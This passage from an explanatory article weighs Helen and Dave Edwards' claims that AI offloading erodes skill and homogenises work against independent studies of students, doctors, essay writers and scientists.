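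Companies could also measure *divergence*, meaning whether colleagues who analyse the same data still reach different conclusions. If five analysts once gave four explanations for a fall in sales and now all give the same one, they may be borrowing it from the same chatbot, or they may have found the right answer. The measure only makes sense for open questions, since people should agree on something like the sum of a column of figures. A company also needs to know how much its people disagreed before they had AI. Managers should be careful about setting targets for either measure, because staff who earn a bonus for overriding the AI will do so even when it is right.

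The Institute has also built a tool called the Irreducible Complexity Index to help people decide which work to keep. A language model works from representations of what people do, such as documents and records, and the Edwardses ask which parts of a job can't be represented without losing something essential. For example, the minutes of a meeting may record that everyone approved the budget but not that the finance director went quiet. Someone who was in the room would know to call her afterwards.

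Edwards also told Product Impact Podcast that biological intelligence has a special ability to find "the adjacent possible", meaning innovations with "a very local, very precise, very specific effect". She thinks these will come only from people operating their own AIs, not from a central system. Her point about local knowledge is sound, since the person who noticed the finance director has information that no model has. But that advantage comes from being there, and it doesn't show that only living things can innovate.

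### Minds for our minds

Most of this advice is for users to change their habits, but Dave Edwards would rather change the products. Steve Jobs called the computer a bicycle for the mind, a tool that takes people further for the same effort. Dave Edwards thinks the comparison no longer fits AI, because a bicycle goes where the rider steers it and AI acts more like a mind. He hopes for "minds for our minds" that would serve the user's purposes rather than an advertiser's.

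He objects to agents that do a job alone and return only the answer. Few managers delegate work this way. If a salesperson asks an agent which customer to call next, it may pick the one who spent the most last year, with no information that a colleague called that customer yesterday and got an angry response. He would put the AI inside a shared product that works more like an institution, where people and AI both take part and the AI checks in as it works.

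The Edwardses call their approach "unDesign". Designers usually try to remove uncertainty so that users never wonder what to do next. The Edwardses want to leave some of it in, because they think people find value in what nobody planned. This is still vague as an instruction to designers. One version might be a chatbot that stops after an hour and asks what the user is trying to decide, a question that would have been useful to Helen Edwards before her workshop.

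Dave Edwards admits that people often like the products he criticizes. A chatbot that interrupts has to compete with one that doesn't, and most people choosing for themselves at the end of a long day will take the easier one. An employer has more reason to pay for a chatbot that interrupts, since it has to deal with the consequences when nobody on the staff can explain the work.

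## Do independent studies support her claims?

Independent research supports narrower versions of four of Edwards' claims: that offloading to AI weakens skill, that the outcome depends on how people use AI, that people don't notice themselves changing, and that AI makes their work more alike. Edwards cites one of these studies, a *Nature* paper about scientists who use AI, but it supports her claims less than some experiments by researchers who weren't testing her ideas.

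### Does offloading weaken skill?

*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from basic cognitive abilities. People learn skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, by practising them. Basic abilities are more general. Working memory, for example, lets someone hold a phone number in mind while looking for a pen. The four psychologists expect AI to damage skills much more than basic abilities.

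Their evidence on learning comes from an experiment that Bastani and others published in 2025. High-school students practised new mathematics over several sessions, some without AI and some with an AI tool that would solve the problems for them. The students with the tool did better than the others during practice, but worse on a later test that everyone took without AI.

The experiment covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in each of three grades, so it can't show what happens over years of schooling. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a much larger analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent far less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions about what they remembered. But nobody assigned these students to use AI, and other changes during those ten years, including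 a pandemic, may have affected the results.

People may also lose a skill they already have. Budzyń and others (2025), whom Cash and colleagues cite, studied doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In the three months before the doctors got an AI detection tool, they found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients. In the next three months, they had the tool for only some patients, and they found adenomas in 22.4% of the others. The patients in the two periods may have differed, though. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so perhaps the doctors had got used to the help and looked less carefully.

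Sam Gilbert, who studies cognition at University College London, told Pillay (2026) in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* that having less incentive to use a mental faculty is different from losing the capacity to use it. Maps gave people less reason to memorise routes but left them able to do it. He doubts that AI will cause widespread loss of skill and points out that people once had similar fears about Google and television.

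Whether a doctor has lost the skill or just stopped looking carefully makes no difference to a patient with a missed adenoma, but it does affect the remedy. A doctor who has lost the skill needs retraining, while one who has stopped looking carefully can start again tomorrow. Gilbert's argument is weaker for the students in the mathematics experiment, because they never acquired the skill.

Gilbert and Cash and colleagues largely agree on basic abilities. People who do brain-training exercises get better at the exercises, but the improvement seldom spreads to other tasks. If practice does little to raise basic abilities, giving it up may do little to lower them. The psychologists caution that schooling does seem to change these abilities modestly, so decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might change them too.

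A much-discussed experiment seems to show that using ChatGPT affects more than skill. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no help. The researchers recorded their brain activity with electrode caps and calculated how strongly the signals from different parts of the head were connected. The connections were strongest in the unaided writers and weakest in the ChatGPT users, who also struggled to quote their own essays. For a fourth session, 18 people returned and switched. Those who went from ChatGPT to writing alone had weaker connectivity in two frequency bands, which the researchers took as a sign that they were not fully engaged.

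Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a study like this needs about 159 participants. People in the fourth session were also writing on topics they had seen before, and there was no comparison group that wrote on a familiar topic with the same tool as before. Weaker connectivity might only reflect a different strategy or lower motivation. The difficulty with quoting is unsurprising, because people can't recite sentences they didn't write. The search-engine users could quote their essays about as well as the unaided writers, even though they had used a tool too. That counts against the idea that all offloading impairs thinking, but it is consistent with Edwards's view, since she doesn't object to older tools.

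A survey by Michael Gerlich of the SBS Swiss Business School is weaker evidence still. *AI may blunt our thinking skills* (Frankel, 2025) reports that Gerlich assessed 666 people using questionnaires and interviews. Those aged 17 to 25 had critical-thinking scores about 45% lower than those over 46, and were 40 to 45% more likely to say they relied on AI. This is only a correlation, and age could explain both the lower scores and the greater reliance on AI, since young people tend to take up new technology sooner and some research suggests that critical thinking is still developing in adolescence.

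Independent studies partly support Edwards' first claim. People who hand over their practice to AI learn less, and they may get worse at things they could already do. None of these studies shows a loss of basic ability, and none measured whether people became worse at setting their own goals, which is the loss she fears most.

### Does it matter how people use AI?

The mathematics experiment had a third group, whose AI tutor asked questions to find gaps in their knowledge instead of giving them the answers. On the final test, these students did no better or worse than those who had practised without AI, so the tutor's approach seems to have prevented the harm. Cash and colleagues also mention early evidence that people improve when they use AI for feedback or study its output as an example, and keep the improvement after losing access.

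AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, covers research in schools more widely. By November 2026 the review included 52 papers that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that some uses looked more promising than others but that almost all came with caveats. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools, so the reviewers warn against applying the findings broadly there.

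Other surveys of the research have been more positive. *The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) from 2025, all generally positive about AI in education. But Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit that found serious flaws in such work. All 39 meta-analyses came out in favour, most likely because something is wrong with the method. David Deming, an economist who read more than 75 studies, mostly randomized trials, is a better guide. In January 2026 he could find only a few good studies, and they showed clearly that AI without guardrails harmed learning. By November, Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, had found some reason for optimism.

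An AI product can lower students' grades even if it is called a tutor. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, discusses a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. If grades follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation in the course's online system fell by 0.90 standard deviations, which suggests that students used the tutor in place of other coursework. First-generation students appeared to lose more than others. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, compares a similar college result with another study by the same researcher, which found tentative evidence that a little AI-powered practice might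 help struggling middle-school pupils with mathematics.

The results outside the classroom also depend on which part of the work people hand over. Melumad and Yun (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania ran seven experiments with 10,462 people for *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. Frankel describes one in which 1,100 volunteers used either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice on it. The ChatGPT users tended to write less and mention fewer facts. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 people who didn't know where such advice came from rated the AI-based advice as less helpful and less trustworthy.

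Both groups in these experiments used a machine to find information. The web searchers then had to open links and combine what they found, whereas the chatbot had already done that for its users. In Edwards' terms, the chatbot users had offloaded some of their sensemaking. The main weakness, raised in PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, is that participants got the same pay however good their advice was. People with a personal stake, such as someone about to dig up her own lawn, might have asked the chatbot more questions.

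The timing of AI use also matters. Pillay describes an experiment by researchers at the universities of Chicago and Toronto, in which people analysed documents and wrote a critical argument. When they were short of time, having AI from the start improved their work. When they had enough time, using it early made their work worse, partly because they remembered less and stuck to the AI's first framing of the problem. People who used it later, after thinking for themselves, engaged more deeply with opposing views. The results support Edwards' advice to set aside time to work on hard problems without AI, at least for teams that aren't on a tight deadline.

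Edwards says that the way people use AI matters, and she credits good outcomes to awareness, agency and accountability. In most of these experiments, though, the researchers decided how people would use AI. The students with the better mathematics tutor, for example, were given that program rather than choosing it because they had noticed a danger. People may not choose the better way on their own. In a later experiment by Gerlich, which Frankel also reports, even volunteers who prided themselves on their critical thinking mostly offloaded the task when they had no guidance. This supports Dave Edwards' plan to change the products more than it supports relying on users to change their habits.

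The studies also partly support this claim. How people use AI clearly affects what they learn, but similar uses don't produce the same result everywhere, and these experiments didn't test her three conditions.

### Do people notice the change?

According to the Product Impact Podcast's account of Edwards' ideas, people who use AI know they are faster but "don't notice they're narrower". One example is the afternoon she spent preparing the workshop with Claude.

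Some research fits her claims. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but did worse on tests than a control group that studied in the usual way. Pillay reports that people tend to be overconfident about the quality of work they do with AI, and that those who rely on it uncritically have less confidence in their own thinking.

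An older experiment shows how easily people can mistake information added by someone else for their own memory. In 2019, as Frankel recounts, researchers at the University of Waterloo gave volunteers a list of words to memorise and let them type it out as an aid. When the researchers secretly added a word to the typed list, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. The experiment didn't involve AI, but a chatbot that adds an idea to someone's notes might have a similar effect.

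In other studies, people noticed many of the effects of using AI. Melumad and Yun's participants reported shallower knowledge after using it, even when the AI summaries came with web links. The ChatGPT users in Kosmyna and colleagues' experiment felt the least ownership of their essays, which was a fair judgement if ChatGPT had written much of them. In a Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University survey of 319 knowledge workers, those who were more confident in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it.

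In all three cases, people were answering a question somebody had asked them. A person who would tell a researcher that an essay doesn't feel like hers may never ask herself about it while writing. Edwards, too, saw the problem with her workshop only when somebody asked. If this reading is right, people can notice the change but seldom check for it, and it might help a lot if a colleague asked them regularly.

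Cash and colleagues list as an open question whether people will mistake AI output for their own thinking, which Edwards calls blending. Researchers could test this directly, because chatbots keep transcripts. They could have people plan something with AI, ask them a week later which ideas were their own, and compare the answers with the transcript.

These studies partly support the claim that people don't notice the changes. People can misjudge how well they are learning, but many recognise that they have thought less. The studies didn't test whether people notice changes in their goals or values, the changes that worry Edwards most.

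### Is there a median pull?

Edwards argues that the median pull arises because AI systems learn from an enormous body of existing human work, which leads them to draw each user towards the centre of what other people have already thought. Users get more done, but their work becomes more average.

Her evidence is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the Chicago sociologist James Evans. The study covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. Based on titles and abstracts, a language model identified 310,957 papers that used AI, and human experts checked a sample. Product Impact Podcast puts the rise in output at 26%, but in the paper, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as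 many citations.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used another language model to turn each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a batch of papers at points p₁ to pₙ, they calculated the average point, c, and then the distance from c to the paper furthest away:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

They call this distance the "knowledge extent". The median extent was 4.63% smaller for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers, and AI papers had a smaller extent in all six sciences. Scientists who cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another's work. The researchers call this "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without building on what the others have done.

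This is good evidence that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics, though the researchers say they can't fully establish that AI is the cause. It is poor evidence for Edwards' explanation, because most of the AI in the study was not generative. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which find patterns in images. A program that sorts pictures of cells, for example, doesn't draft a scientist's argument or suggest what to study next. Hao and colleagues think the availability of data is a major reason for the narrowing, because AI works best where data is plentiful. Their results for generative AI are consistent with the older pattern but preliminary.

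A narrower field also doesn't prove that individual scientists think less independently. Suppose ten geologists each consider carefully what to study, and seven choose earthquakes because the records are good enough for AI to analyse. The field has narrowed, even though nobody copied anyone else. Conversely, if ten geologists each accepted the first topic a chatbot suggested, they might end up with ten different topics without any independent thought. Drawing conclusions about individuals from a pattern in a group is what statisticians call the ecological fallacy. The study also found that the work that followed from a single AI paper covered 3.46% more ground, on average, than the work that followed from other papers, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that AI simply pulls research towards the middle.

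AI can even widen the range of topics scientists study. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, provided structures for many proteins whose shapes were unknown. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on those proteins then rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins whose structures scientists already had. This fits the explanation about data, since scientists moved into neglected areas once AI had given them data to work with. Ordinary users may explore more widely too. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, found that people who took up chatbots visited a wider range of websites, although this doesn't show that their thoughts became more varied.

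Edwards would do better to cite experiments on generative AI. In the Pennsylvania research on advice, people who had used AI wrote less distinctive and less helpful advice. *PAUSE* describes a 2024 study of novice designers, whose designs varied less when they used the image generator Midjourney than when they used a simple image search or no aid. They often copied elements from Midjourney's pictures. These studies are much smaller than the one in *Nature*, and novices may copy more than experienced designers would. But they compare what people produce with and without generative AI, which is what her claim is about.

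Independent studies partly support Edwards's claim that AI pulls people toward the median. Generative AI can make people's work more alike, and scientists who use AI of any kind publish more papers but on a narrower range of topics. Studies have not tested whether people who use AI also think less independently.
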